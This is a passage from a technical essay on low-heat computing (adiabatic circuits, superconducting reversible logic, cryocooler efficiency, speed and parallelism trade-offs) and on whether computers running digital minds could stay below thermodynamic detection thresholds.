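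A floor of 6% can erase an adiabatic circuit's energy advantage, because the circuit charges its wires in every cycle, even when the data stay the same. An ordinary circuit uses switching energy only when a bit changes. If a bit changes in one cycle out of ten, an ordinary wire loses ½CV² at each change, or an average of 0.05CV² per cycle. If an adiabatic wire of the same capacitance moves CV² in every cycle and loses 6% of it, it loses 0.06CV² per cycle, slightly more than the ordinary wire.

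Styles with stricter timing might avoid the floor, but they move more energy. In Thornton's tests, S2LAL circuits moved about five times as much energy per cycle as the program's standard style on the first set of circuits and almost nine times as much on a second set. RENESIS does not model the resonator, whose losses would add to those it calculates. Thornton thinks that adiabatic logic suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, with ordinary logic used for control. One suggested use is the arithmetic in AI accelerators, so the method could apply to much of the work of an AI-based digital mind.

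### Inductors made from superconductors

DeBenedictis proposes replacing copper coils with superconducting ones, which have no resistance to a steady current. An existing spiral made for a quantum computer has a Q of 1,172, about 90 times the figure for copper. His preferred version, the kinetic inductor, stores energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. Kinetic inductors have little magnetic field to disturb their neighbours, so designers can pack them closely together. Designers can also place them directly above the logic they supply.

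He tested the idea by simulating a resonator driving reversible logic. As the data change, different wires connect to the supply, which shifts the capacitance and disturbs the oscillation. The simulation included this effect, which a simple formula misses. Resistors damp the disturbances but lose some energy. Together, the logic and resistors lost about one-thirtieth of the energy that entered the circuit, leaving the rest for the next cycle.

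That would be a thirtyfold reduction, assuming an ordinary circuit would turn all of the same energy into heat. It is far better than anything Ice River achieved, but the result is simulated and covers only the circuit, not the energy needed to keep the superconductors cold.

The amount of energy the inductors can hold is also limited. DeBenedictis considers Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers and already operates at 4 kelvins. It measures 4 millimetres on each side and gives off between 10 and 165 milliwatts. He estimates that a single layer of kinetic inductors over the same area could handle 425 milliwatts at 1 gigahertz, which would be enough. A chip of about 1 square centimetre could replace a room-temperature chip that uses 14 watts, if the cold let it run at 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt.

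AI accelerators use far more power in a small area. An Nvidia B200, which uses about a kilowatt, would need hundreds of layers. DeBenedictis suggests borrowing methods from flash memory manufacturing, which already stacks many layers of storage on one chip, but nobody has made an inductor that way. He expects reversible logic to be used commercially first in the electronics that control quantum computers, where the chips are already cold and even milliwatts of heat are a problem. He doesn't claim that it will replace CMOS in general.

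## Superconducting reversible circuits and the refrigerators they need

DeBenedictis would use superconductors only for the inductors. Other engineers build the logic from superconductors too, which removes most of the resistance that turns energy into heat. In 2025 a circuit of this kind moved bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy per step. But superconducting circuits work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and a refrigerator uses hundreds or thousands of joules to remove each joule of heat they release.

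### How a loop holds a bit

The metal niobium loses all resistance to a steady current below about 9 kelvins. A current in a closed niobium loop keeps circulating without a power supply, and the magnetic flux it produces comes in whole multiples of the flux quantum Φ₀, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. The loop can store a bit as one flux quantum or none, or as a current that runs clockwise or anticlockwise.

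To change the bit, a flux quantum has to enter or leave the loop. It does so through a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors that carries current without resistance up to a certain limit. As the flux quantum crosses, a short voltage pulse appears across the junction. If a current I is flowing through the junction, the supply delivers an energy of

*E = I × Φ₀*

At 15 microamps this is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 100,000 times less than Thornton's figure for switching in an ordinary chip but still 770 times Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvins. Reducing the current reduces the loss in proportion, as long as the current can move the flux quantum.

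### Moving bits for less than kT ln 2

Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, found how small that current can be. They made a ring of 256 junctions, 12.9 millimetres around, and inserted up to 24 flux quanta, each of which forms a small vortex of current that represents a bit. A steady current pushed the vortices around the ring, and the voltage across the ring showed how fast they moved. Each vortex crosses every junction once per lap, so shifting it from one junction to the next dissipates IΦ₀/256, where I is now the current for the whole ring. This falls below kT ln 2 when I is less than 5 microamps, or 20 nanoamps per junction.

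A single vortex needed more current than that to start moving, because small irregularities held it in place. When the ring held more than nine vortices, they came loose below the threshold, probably because vortices repel one another. Faster vortices lost more energy, but the loss per shift stayed under kT ln 2 at speeds up to 1.4 billion laps per second.

Landauer's limit allows this because a shift, like a NOT gate, loses no information. The remaining loss is a kind of friction, and it adds up over distance. A lap takes 256 shifts, so at the highest of these speeds, moving one bit through a full lap dissipates about 256 kT ln 2. The measurement excludes energy lost in the resistors that spread the current evenly among the junctions.

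The ring has no gates to combine its bits, so it is not a computer. Tolpygo and colleagues describe low-energy shifting as a prerequisite for reversible logic, which constantly has to move data between gates. They also tested a second ring that included 130 nSQUIDs, two-junction devices designed for reversible logic. Its lowest loss was about 16 kT ln 2 per shift. They suspect that the ring lost energy because the vortices sped up in the ordinary sections and slowed down in the nSQUID sections, and that stray magnetic flux trapped in the chip added to the loss. *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018) reports that an earlier nSQUID register lost only a few kT, so the new ring's layout may explain more of the loss than the nSQUIDs do.

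### Gates that switch gradually

Engineers have gone further towards working logic with the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, a superconducting loop with two junctions. A clock current gradually changes the loop's energy from a single well into two. Meanwhile, a small input current tilts the wells so that the loop settles into one of them, which sets the direction of the loop's own current. When the clock current falls, the wells merge and most of the energy returns to the clock.

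*Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* cites a measurement of 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch at 5 gigahertz, about 250 times Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvins. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2019) reports simulations in which basic gates lose less than kT. MANA, a microprocessor built with adiabatic quantum-flux-parametrons, has a stated energy use of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation of each device, or 35 times the limit.

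Ordinary logic built from flux parametrons wastes energy when a gate's inputs differ. The usual gate takes three inputs and outputs the majority value. As it resets, it pushes back on the minority input, which ends up in the higher of its two energy wells and drops into the lower one. The drop releases several orders of magnitude more energy than kT ln 2. Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, proposes copying the inputs first and then erasing the copies in a special gate, dissipating kT ln 2 for each. Herr calculates that with realistic manufacturing variation, the average dissipation would be about seven times kT ln 2. The design would also do about a thousandth as much computing per unit of chip area as faster superconducting logic.

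Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated a NAND gate made from two coupled flux parametrons. The gate keeps one of its inputs, so it loses only half a bit and could in theory release as little as 0.35 kT. The simulated versions generally needed 10 to 100 times that. The measurements below the limit are for moving bits, so the evidence for sub-kT logic in superconductors still comes from calculations.

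### A vortex as a memory bit

In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a vortex in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick at 4.2 kelvins. Pairs of defects a few nanometres apart gave the vortex two resting places, which could stand for the 0 and 1 of a memory bit. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor on a sharp tip tracked it. The team calculated the work done on the vortex from the force and how far the vortex lagged behind it.

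They estimate that erasing the bit takes about five times Landauer's limit at 150,000 operations per second, and they expect about ten times the limit at up to 250 million. The first figure comes from a simulation based on the measured wells, because a continuous back-and-forth drive cannot perform a true erasure.

The pair of defects behind the simulation would make a poor memory because its barrier was so low that heat alone knocked the vortex across about 7,000 times a second. A stored bit would last about a seventh of a millisecond. Reliable storage needs a higher barrier, as with the glass bead. According to the team's model, a vortex in another pair would stay put for about 12 days on average, but moving it took more work.

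### A proposal using spins

*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing bits in the spins of holes, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges. Each hole sits in a tiny trap in germanium. Voltage pulses move the middle hole of three between two traps, where its spin turns about different axes. The neighbouring spins change how fast it turns, so pulses of the right length flip it only if both neighbours point down. This operation is a Toffoli gate, apart from a quantum phase that does not affect ordinary bits.

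Nobody has built the gate in this form. Loss calculates that it would use 125 kT ln 2 per operation at 4 kelvins, given the electrical losses assumed in an earlier experiment. Smaller electrodes, better insulators and lower voltages could reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.7 kT ln 2. Loss thinks the holes will probably need larger pulses, which could raise the reduced figure to as much as 1.6 kT ln 2. These figures assume a pulse source that recovers its energy. The electronics behind that source would use more energy than the gates and their error correction combined, unless about 5 million cells shared each source.

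### What the refrigerator adds

A refrigerator takes heat Q from a chip at 4.2 kelvins and uses work W to push it into a room at 300 kelvins. The room receives both, Q + W. The chip's surroundings lose entropy Q/4.2, and the room must gain at least as much:

*(Q + W)/300 ≥ Q/4.2*

Solving for the work gives

*W ≥ Q × (300 − 4.2)/4.2 ≈ 70 Q*

Even a perfect refrigerator therefore needs 70 joules to remove one.

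If the chip erases a bit, Q is at least k × 4.2 × ln 2. The heat that reaches the room is then at least

*(300/4.2) × k × 4.2 × ln 2 = k × 300 × ln 2*

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase information, because with the refrigerator's energy included, that minimum is still Landauer's limit at room temperature. Cooling can still reduce a reversible circuit's total energy use if superconductors cut its friction-like losses by a larger factor than the refrigerator multiplies them.

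Real refrigerators are much less efficient than the ideal, and small ones are the least efficient. *Fundamental of cryogenics (for superconducting RF technology)* (2013) reports that large helium plants reach 25 to 30% of ideal efficiency at 4.2 kelvins. *Cryostat Design* (2015) gives a working figure of about 360 watts of input power per watt of heat removed, which corresponds to 20%. Tolpygo's *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) also gives around 20% for the largest machines, but about 2% for pulse-tube coolers that remove 1.5 watts. A pulse-tube cooler compresses and expands helium gas in a tube with no moving parts at the cold end. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025) gives a better figure for the 10-to-15-kilowatt models used in quantum computers, roughly 1,500 watts per watt removed.

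*Cooling power analysis of a small scale 4 K pulse tube cryocooler* (Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of what may be the most efficient small cooler. The cooler removed 240 milliwatts of heat at 4.2 kelvins using 1.3 kilowatts of electricity. According to the paper, coolers that draw 1 to 10 kilowatts usually remove 40 to 160 milliwatts per kilowatt.

| Refrigerator at 4.2 kelvins | Watts used per watt removed | Share of the ideal |
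|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 70 | 100% |
| Large helium plant | 235 to 360 | 20 to 30% |
| Mid-sized pulse-tube cooler | 1,500 to 3,500 | 2 to 5% |
| Schmidt and colleagues' small cooler | 5,400 | 1.3% |
| Typical cooler drawing 1 to 10 kilowatts | 6,000 to 25,000 | 0.3 to 1.1% |

These multipliers would cancel the saving from DeBenedictis's hypothetical cold chip, which could replace a 14-watt chip. Lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.4 would reduce the circulating power to about 2.2 watts, and losing one-thirtieth of that would release 75 milliwatts of heat. A large plant would use 18 to 27 watts to remove it, and the small cooler would use about 400.

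Tolpygo's ring is much more efficient. With the small cooler, a shift that dissipates kT ln 2 at the circuit's operating temperature would draw about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules from the wall socket. That is 76 times Landauer's limit at room temperature, but about 14,000 times less than Thornton's figure for one switching event in an ordinary chip.

### A computer on a small cooler

Schmidt and colleagues' compressor fits a standard equipment rack, uses air cooling and plugs into an ordinary single-phase socket. Suppose an operator attached a superconducting computer to it and half of the cooling power, 120 milliwatts, was left for logic after heat had leaked in through wires and radiation. Suppose also that one arithmetic operation took 10,000 gate switches. This is more than the 350 or so estimated for an ordinary chip, because flux parametrons switch on every clock cycle and need many extra gates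 to pass signals along. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how strongly the result depends on the loss per switch:

| Loss per switch in the cold | Basis | Operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ joules | Measured on one flux parametron | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Stated for MANA's devices | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| 4 × 10⁻²³ joules (kT ln 2) | Measured for shifts, not for gates | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |

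The whole machine would draw 1.3 kilowatts for cooling, plus the power for its room-temperature electronics. It would save no energy over an H100 at the measured loss. If each switch dissipated kT ln 2, the same wall power could run the equivalent of 300 H100s.

Nobody can build such a machine yet. Even the first row would need about 5 billion junctions at 5 gigahertz, while the largest working superconducting digital circuits that Tolpygo found in 2016 had about 100,000. Memory is another obstacle. An MIT team recently made a superconducting memory cell that keeps its data without power, and showed that it could switch one cell without disturbing its neighbours. According to team member Jagadeesh Moodera, cited in the Taiwanese news report *麻省理工學院研發超導記憶體單元 微型三明治結構助電腦大幅省電* (何, 2026), cold computers still lack suitable memory and control components. The team still has to shrink the cells and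 build dense arrays. An operator could keep the memory at room temperature instead, but every wire into the cold would bring in heat.

### Would the refrigerator give the computer away?

An ordinary computer uses much less power when its operator pauses it, but a cold computer's refrigerator has to keep running, or the circuits warm up and lose any bits stored as circulating currents. In tests, Schmidt and colleagues could turn their compressor down only from 1.3 kilowatts to 900 watts, and cooling from room temperature to 4.2 kelvins took 85 minutes. The load would therefore be steady day and night, the pattern that led Kuwaiti inspectors to illegal cryptocurrency mines. But 1.3 kilowatts would add less than a fifth to the average draw of an ordinary house in Al-Wafra, and a steady load that small is hard to distinguish from that of a few old freezers.

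A larger operator would have to choose between efficiency and concealment. Many small coolers in separate buildings would each draw little power, but they would use at least 15 times as much electricity per watt of heat removed as a large plant. A single 10-megawatt plant could remove about 28 kilowatts of heat at 4.2 kelvins, more than 100,000 of the small coolers could remove together. But it would make the site detectable by satellite again, and helium plants of that size are unusual outside particle accelerators and the gas industry.

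Helium deliveries would reveal less than they once did. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (Rubin, Norman and Radulaski, 2026) describes how laboratories have moved from liquid helium, which boils away, to closed machines that reuse the same gas. A small cooler would need only an initial filling and occasional maintenance. Sales of the rare isotope helium-3 would be easier to follow, but only machines that run below about 1 kelvin, such as many quantum computers, need it.

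Pulse-tube coolers also make a rhythmic noise as a valve switches the helium between high and low pressure. Neighbours might notice it coming from a house, as some do with illegal cryptocurrency mines. Soundproofing could muffle it, and it would attract no attention in a hospital or laboratory. Magnetic resonance scanners and vacuum pumps in chip factories use similar refrigerators. *Application Fields of High-Temperature Superconductors*, a review from 2003, put worldwide sales of one common type at about 10,000 a year. A cooler in a suburban garage would be good grounds for an inspection, but in a physics department an inspector would still have to find out what it was cooling. That will become harder if quantum computing spreads, because many quantum computers need the same equipment.

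## What low heat costs in speed, hardware and errors

An operator can reduce heat without a refrigerator by running adiabatic chips slowly at room temperature. Each chip then does less work, so the operator has to buy more chips or let the minds run more slowly. The third premise of the case against thermodynamic detection is that these drawbacks do not cancel the saving.

### Half the heat for twice the chips

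The energy an adiabatic chip loses per operation is proportional to its clock speed, so halving the clock halves it. The chip also performs half as many operations per second, which brings its power down to a quarter. Two such chips do the work of the original and together give off half its heat. If the original chip draws a power P and the operator slows the clock by a factor k, then

*power per chip = P/k²*

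and k chips are needed to do the same work, so

*total power = k × P/k² = P/k*

An ordinary chip gains little from running slower, because it turns about CV² into heat in each switching cycle at any speed. At the same voltage, two ordinary chips at half speed give off as much heat as one at full speed.

*How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) credits Hannah Earley, now at Vaire, with precisely calculating in 2022 how heat relates to speed. AI is well suited to trading speed for lower heat because much of its work already runs on many processors at once. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which saves space and shortens the distance data has to travel.

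Suppose that an adiabatic chip at full speed did as much work as an H100 and drew as much power. A site with 1,000 of them would draw 1 megawatt. To do the same work on 10 kilowatts, a hundredth of the power, the operator would need 100,000 chips, each running at a hundredth of full speed and drawing a tenth of a watt. If a chip cost $20,000, the extra 99,000 would cost about $2 billion. The site would save roughly 8.7 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth less than $1 million at 10 cents each, so only an operator who cared a great deal about secrecy would buy the extra chips.

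Much cheaper chips would change the calculation. Hanson writes the cost of each unit of computing as

*cost = p/v + qv*

where v is the speed, p reflects the price of hardware and q the price of energy and cooling. The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal. Running k times slower than that multiplies the hardware cost by k and divides the energy cost by k, so the total rises by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2. An operator who started from the cheapest speed could halve the heat for 25% more money. A tenfold cut would cost five times as much, and a hundredfold cut 50 times as much.

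### Where leakage ends the trade

Leakage sets a limit that money cannot remove. Every chip leaks for as long as it is switched on, and the trade keeps adding chips. If leakage at full speed is a fraction ε of the energy lost in switching, then slowing the clock k times changes the total heat to

*(1/k + εk) × switching loss at full speed*

The heat is lowest when k = 1/√ε. Beyond that point, the added chips leak more than the slower clock saves.

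| Leakage as a share of switching loss at full speed | Best slowdown, and multiple of chips needed | Reduction in total heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.25-fold |
| 1/100 | 10 | 5-fold |
| 1/10,000 | 100 | 50-fold |
| 1/40,000 | 200 | 100-fold |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500-fold |

The first row corresponds to DeBenedictis's planning figure for ordinary transistors, where leakage is a fifth of a chip's power. With such transistors, the trade is hardly worth making. The 100,000 chips at the site would be enough only if there were no leakage. If leakage were one part in 40,000, the same hundredfold cut would take 200,000 chips.

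Equipment that supports the chips can also reduce the saving. If each of the 100,000 chips needed 1 watt for memory, networking and standby circuits, the site would draw 110 kilowatts instead of 10, and the hundredfold cut in power would shrink to ninefold. To avoid this, the operator would have to make the supporting equipment as energy-efficient as the logic.

### Work that has to happen in order

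More chips help only if the work can be divided among them. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, compared two idealised computers that must finish N operations by a deadline D. Each operation erases a bit, and the faster it happens, the more heat it releases. A serial computer, which does one operation at a time, has to speed up as the problem grows:

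*energy per operation = kT ln 2 + aN/D*

Here k is Boltzmann's constant again, and a measures how much energy the hardware loses by hurrying. A parallel computer shares the work among n processors, so each has n times as long for every operation:

*energy per operation = kT ln 2 + aN/(nD)*

If n grows in proportion to N, the energy per operation stays the same. Doing twice the work by the same deadline then takes only twice the power on the parallel computer, compared with four times the power on a fast serial computer. This difference matters when power must stay under a fixed limit, such as a detection threshold.

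Reversible operations have no kT ln 2 term, so only the heat that depends on speed remains. Removing the term makes almost no difference at high clock speeds. Konopik and colleagues estimate the coefficient *a* at about 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds from measurements of an Intel processor. At a billion operations per second, the speed-dependent heat is then about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, roughly three billion times the kT ln 2 of energy for erasing a bit.

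Konopik and colleagues extrapolate from the same processor to a parallel computer in which each processor takes one second per operation. By their formula, an operation would use only about four times Landauer's limit, but the computer would need a billion times as many processors to match the original speed overall. The extrapolation assumes that all the energy the Intel chip uses per operation would fall with its clock speed, which is roughly true of adiabatic circuits but not of ordinary ones. Better devices could lower *a* itself. The lowest measured value the paper cites, from molecular magnets at about 1 kelvin, is a billion times lower. Quantum mechanics may allow values more than 10,000 times lower still, but Konopik and colleagues know of no proposed system that would reach them. Nobody has established the least energy that a reversible computer must lose at a given speed, and Frank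 and Shukla list finding it as a goal for further research.

Most real programs are partly serial. Konopik and colleagues find that if a share s of the operations must happen one after another, the heat caused by haste is

*(s√n + √(1 − s))²*

times as high as for a fully parallel program. With about 10,000 processors, a serial share of 0.1% adds 20% to this heat. A share of 1% makes it four times as high, and 10% makes it 120 times as high, because one processor has to race through the serial part while the others wait.

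Dividing the work also adds operations, since the processors have to exchange data. If this increases the number of operations by half, each one must also run 1.5 times as fast to meet the deadline, so a reversible computer gives off 1.5², or 2.25, times as much heat. In the model, parallel computing is still better for large problems as long as the extra operations grow more slowly than n^(3/2).

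Leakage matters less in Konopik and colleagues' analysis than in the table above, because they assume that supply voltage falls in proportion to clock speed. Leakage then adds a constant amount of heat to each operation and never makes slowing down counterproductive. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold at low power, where an operator trying to minimise heat would work. Transistors also need a minimum voltage to switch properly, so the table is probably the better guide to very slow chips.

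The work of running a mind should be easy to divide among many processors, because a brain's billions of cells work at the same time and each is slow by electronic standards. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about a society of brain emulations, predicts that the hardware for them will be very parallel. Suppose that an emulation advances in steps of one millisecond and that the longest chain of dependent operations in each step is 1,000 operations long. To keep pace with a human, the computer would have to do a million operations in sequence every second, so its clock speed would have to be at least about 1 megahertz.

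Language models write one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. To produce 50 fragments per second, a model with 100 layers, each needing 100 operations in sequence, would have to do 500,000 sequential operations per second. These chain lengths are guesses, but both examples allow a clock about a thousand times slower than an ordinary chip's. That is close to the speed at which a transistor circuit might achieve the 4,000-fold gain that Vaire is aiming for. Uncomputation would add steps, so the clock could not be slowed as much. Finding the best combination of processor count, clock speed and erasure schedule is still an open problem, according to Thumann and Soloveichik.

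### Running the mind itself slowly

If a mind does not have to keep up with the outside world, the operator can slow it down instead of buying more chips. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls an emulation that runs at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. He expects an emulation's running cost to be proportional to its speed, at least between a millionth of human speed and a million times human speed. Emulations that can no longer compete for work could retire cheaply at low speed.

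When a mind is slowed down on adiabatic hardware, its heat can fall even faster than its cost. A mind that draws 1 kilowatt at normal speed would draw 1 watt at a thousandth of that speed if the operator gave it a thousandth of the hardware. If it instead kept all its hardware and the clock ran a thousand times slower, it would draw a thousandth of a watt, not counting leakage and memory.

Memory limits how much slowing a mind down can save, because a slow mind has as much to store as a fast one. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* how Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed worth running. Halving a mind's speed halves its computing cost but leaves its storage cost unchanged, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once storage costs about as much as computing. Using prices at the time and estimates of the brain's capacity, Hanson put that speed between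 a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth, at which a mind running since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

As a mind is slowed down, the limit for power could come much sooner than the limit for cost. The 125 terabytes assumed earlier for a mind's state would fill five 30-terabyte hard disks. If each disk drew 6 watts, storage would use 30 watts. Below 3% of normal speed, that is more than the computing would use. Memory that needs no power when idle, such as flash, would allow much slower minds.

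Slow minds complicate a cap because a thousand minds running at a thousandth of normal speed need only as much computing as one mind at normal speed. On the same chips, they give off the same heat, apart from what the extra memory adds. Heat is therefore a better guide to how much experience a computer produces each second than to how many minds it holds.

How a regulator should count these minds depends on what the cap is for. A mind running at a thousandth of normal speed lives through about nine hours in a calendar year. If the cap is meant to limit suffering or the cost of welfare, it makes sense to count subjective time, so this mind should take a thousandth of a place. There is also a case for giving slower minds less weight in elections, since otherwise anyone could run a thousand slow voters for little more than the price of one normal-speed voter. Hanson thinks that giving every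 emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring.

A cap meant to protect individuals should count the slow mind in full. Its captor can speed it up at any time by moving it to more hardware, so inspectors can infer little about its past or future experience from its speed on the day they visit. For the same reason, a limit on subjective time would have to cover a whole year's running, not a single reading. It would probably be best to limit both the number of minds and their total subjective time. Thermodynamic detection can help to enforce only the second limit. Hanson doubts that the first would be easy to enforce by other means, since he thinks regulating copying worldwide would need strong surveillance that is hard to manage.

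### Heat from correcting errors

Even a perfectly reversible program cannot avoid every erasure, because hardware errors occur. Thermal noise, radiation or a faulty part can flip a bit. Computers store extra check bits so that they can find the changed bit and flip it back, but this leaves them with a record of where the error was. The record came from a random physical event rather than the program, so the computer cannot uncompute it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* points out that a machine can put off the erasure by moving the error into a spare bit, but it has to reset the spare before using it again.

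For a single mind, correcting errors releases very little heat. Identifying one wrong bit among 10¹⁵ takes about 50 bits of information. If each bit of the mind's state flipped once in 30 years on average, the computer would have to correct about a million errors and erase 50 million bits every second. That would release about 10⁻¹³ watts at Landauer's limit, or 0.15 millionths of a watt at Thornton's figure for ordinary switching. Checking the memory also takes operations, but checking every bit once an hour comes to about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second, far fewer than the 10¹⁷ bits of intermediate results the computer was assumed to produce.

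An error that the computer fails to correct in time could release more heat. If a bit has changed before the backward run, uncomputation may not return the scratch memory to zero, and the computer then has to erase whatever is left. In the worst case, one error would spoil a millisecond of intermediate results, or 10¹⁴ bits, and erasing them would release 0.3 joules at Thornton's figure. One such failure a second would add 0.3 watts. If every step failed, the machine would release 300 watts, the same as if it erased everything as it went.

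As in ordinary chips, thermal errors become much rarer as signal energy rises. At 10¹⁷ bits a second, a signal energy of 39 kT gives about one error a second, and 63 kT gives about one every 700 years. Larger signals produce more heat in an ordinary chip, but an adiabatic chip recovers most of the signal energy, so it can gain the same reliability with less extra heat. Transistor signals are already far above both levels, at hundreds of thousands of kT. Thermal errors would matter more in circuits with very low energy barriers, such as the one in which a superconducting vortex hopped between its resting places thousands of times a second.

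### Waste heat and alien civilisations

The most direct debate about these costs was among people trying to explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for their waste heat, since a civilisation that captured most of its star's light would emit infrared radiation. Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI and the physical limits of computing, argued that advanced civilisations would instead compute at very low temperatures on reversible hardware and emit almost no heat.

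Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković gave another reason for the silence in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Even a civilisation with reversible computers would have to erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Its background radiation is now about 3 kelvins and will approach 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures, so a patient civilisation might gather resources now and sleep until the universe was colder. While it slept it would use little energy, which would make it nearly invisible even if it wasn't trying to hide.

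Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that waiting gains nothing. They argued mainly that a civilisation need not send the entropy from its errors into the background radiation. Any two bodies at different temperatures can drive an engine that powers the erasures, with the cooler body absorbing the entropy. The number of erasures depends on how much more entropy the bodies can absorb, not on the temperature of the sky. A civilisation would have a reason to wait only once it had brought all the matter within reach to a single temperature.

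They also objected that Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had treated error correction as the only cost. The machinery of a computer has friction as well, which falls as it runs more slowly. Errors arrive at a steady rate, so a slower operation gives them more time to occur. If an operation takes a time τ, the total entropy it creates is

*friction/τ + error rate × τ*

with suitable constants in each term. There is a best speed, just as there is with leakage, and a civilisation that wanted to save energy would compute steadily at that speed instead of sleeping.

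Bennett and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt the waiting hypothesis, though they note that a more realistic model of the expanding universe could undermine both sides' calculations. Their argument weakens Cannell's hypothesis much less. A civilisation that followed their advice would still avoid letting heat escape into space, because it could never recover the order it lost that way.

A computer on Earth would also have a best speed, since the existence of one depends only on friction and errors. In a transistor circuit, leakage has the same effect as errors but is far larger, so it would set the best speed instead.

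The argument about storing entropy applies here only for a while. An operator could let a cold store absorb a computer's heat, but the store would eventually warm up, and the refrigerator that cooled it would already have released heat elsewhere. Waiting for colder surroundings doesn't help an operator who wants to run the minds within years on a planet that stays near 300 kelvins.

A computer on Earth is also easier to hide because it sits among millions of warm buildings. Its operator only has to bring its heat down to what a neighbour's heating or a shop's refrigerators give off. A civilisation using a star's whole output would have to cut its emissions enormously to escape notice, because astronomers look for waste heat against a sky at 3 kelvins.

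## How many minds could run below a detection threshold

The fourth premise of the case against thermodynamic detection is that a mind needs only a modest rate of operations. That rate multiplied by the energy per operation gives the power each mind draws, which determines how many minds could run below a detection threshold.

Most of the uncertainty in how many minds could run below a detection threshold comes from how many operations per second a mind needs. Nobody has measured that rate, and published estimates differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. The energy per operation is less uncertain because engineers can measure it on existing chips.

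### Estimates of the rate a mind needs

Researchers usually count floating-point operations, which are steps such as addition and multiplication on numbers written in a kind of scientific notation. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, so the estimates are of how many of these operations a computer would need to do a brain's work.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the brain's computation mainly from its synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals, called spikes, per second. One operation per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike, to cover learning and more complicated synapses, raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more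 likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gave a chance of under 10% that more than 10²¹ is needed.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses a central figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second and a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, so it adds no independent support for that number. It also considers smaller minds. Much of the brain runs the body, and people born with only one hemisphere can function normally, so the parts needed for a mind might take only 10¹⁴. Llama-2 7B, a small language model, needs 1.4 × 10¹² to process 100 word fragments a second. For the much larger Llama-3 405B, the paper gives 8 × 10¹⁴, although its own rule of two operations per parameter for each fragment gives 8 × 10¹³. Neither model has a strong claim to be a mind,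 but the paper suggests that this is because of how they are built and trained, not their size.

Estimates for brain emulation are higher. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 emulation roadmap followed a workshop that considered three levels of biological detail most plausible. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the roadmap's figures for these levels as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS. The roadmap's full range is 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the hardware requirements radically uncertain, because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation can leave out.

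### Why the estimates are so far apart

One reason is that Carlsmith asked what it takes to perform the brain's tasks by any method, while an emulation has to reproduce the way a brain does them.

How often the computer updates each synapse also makes a big difference. Carlsmith counts work only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically 10,000 times a second, although nearly all of these updates find no new spike. At one operation per update, this takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per second. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, written with help from an AI model, gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for a moderately detailed emulation at normal speed, with 98% of the work in the synapses. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of the synaptic work. The neurons still need about 3 × 10¹⁷, and the essay's final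 range is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸.

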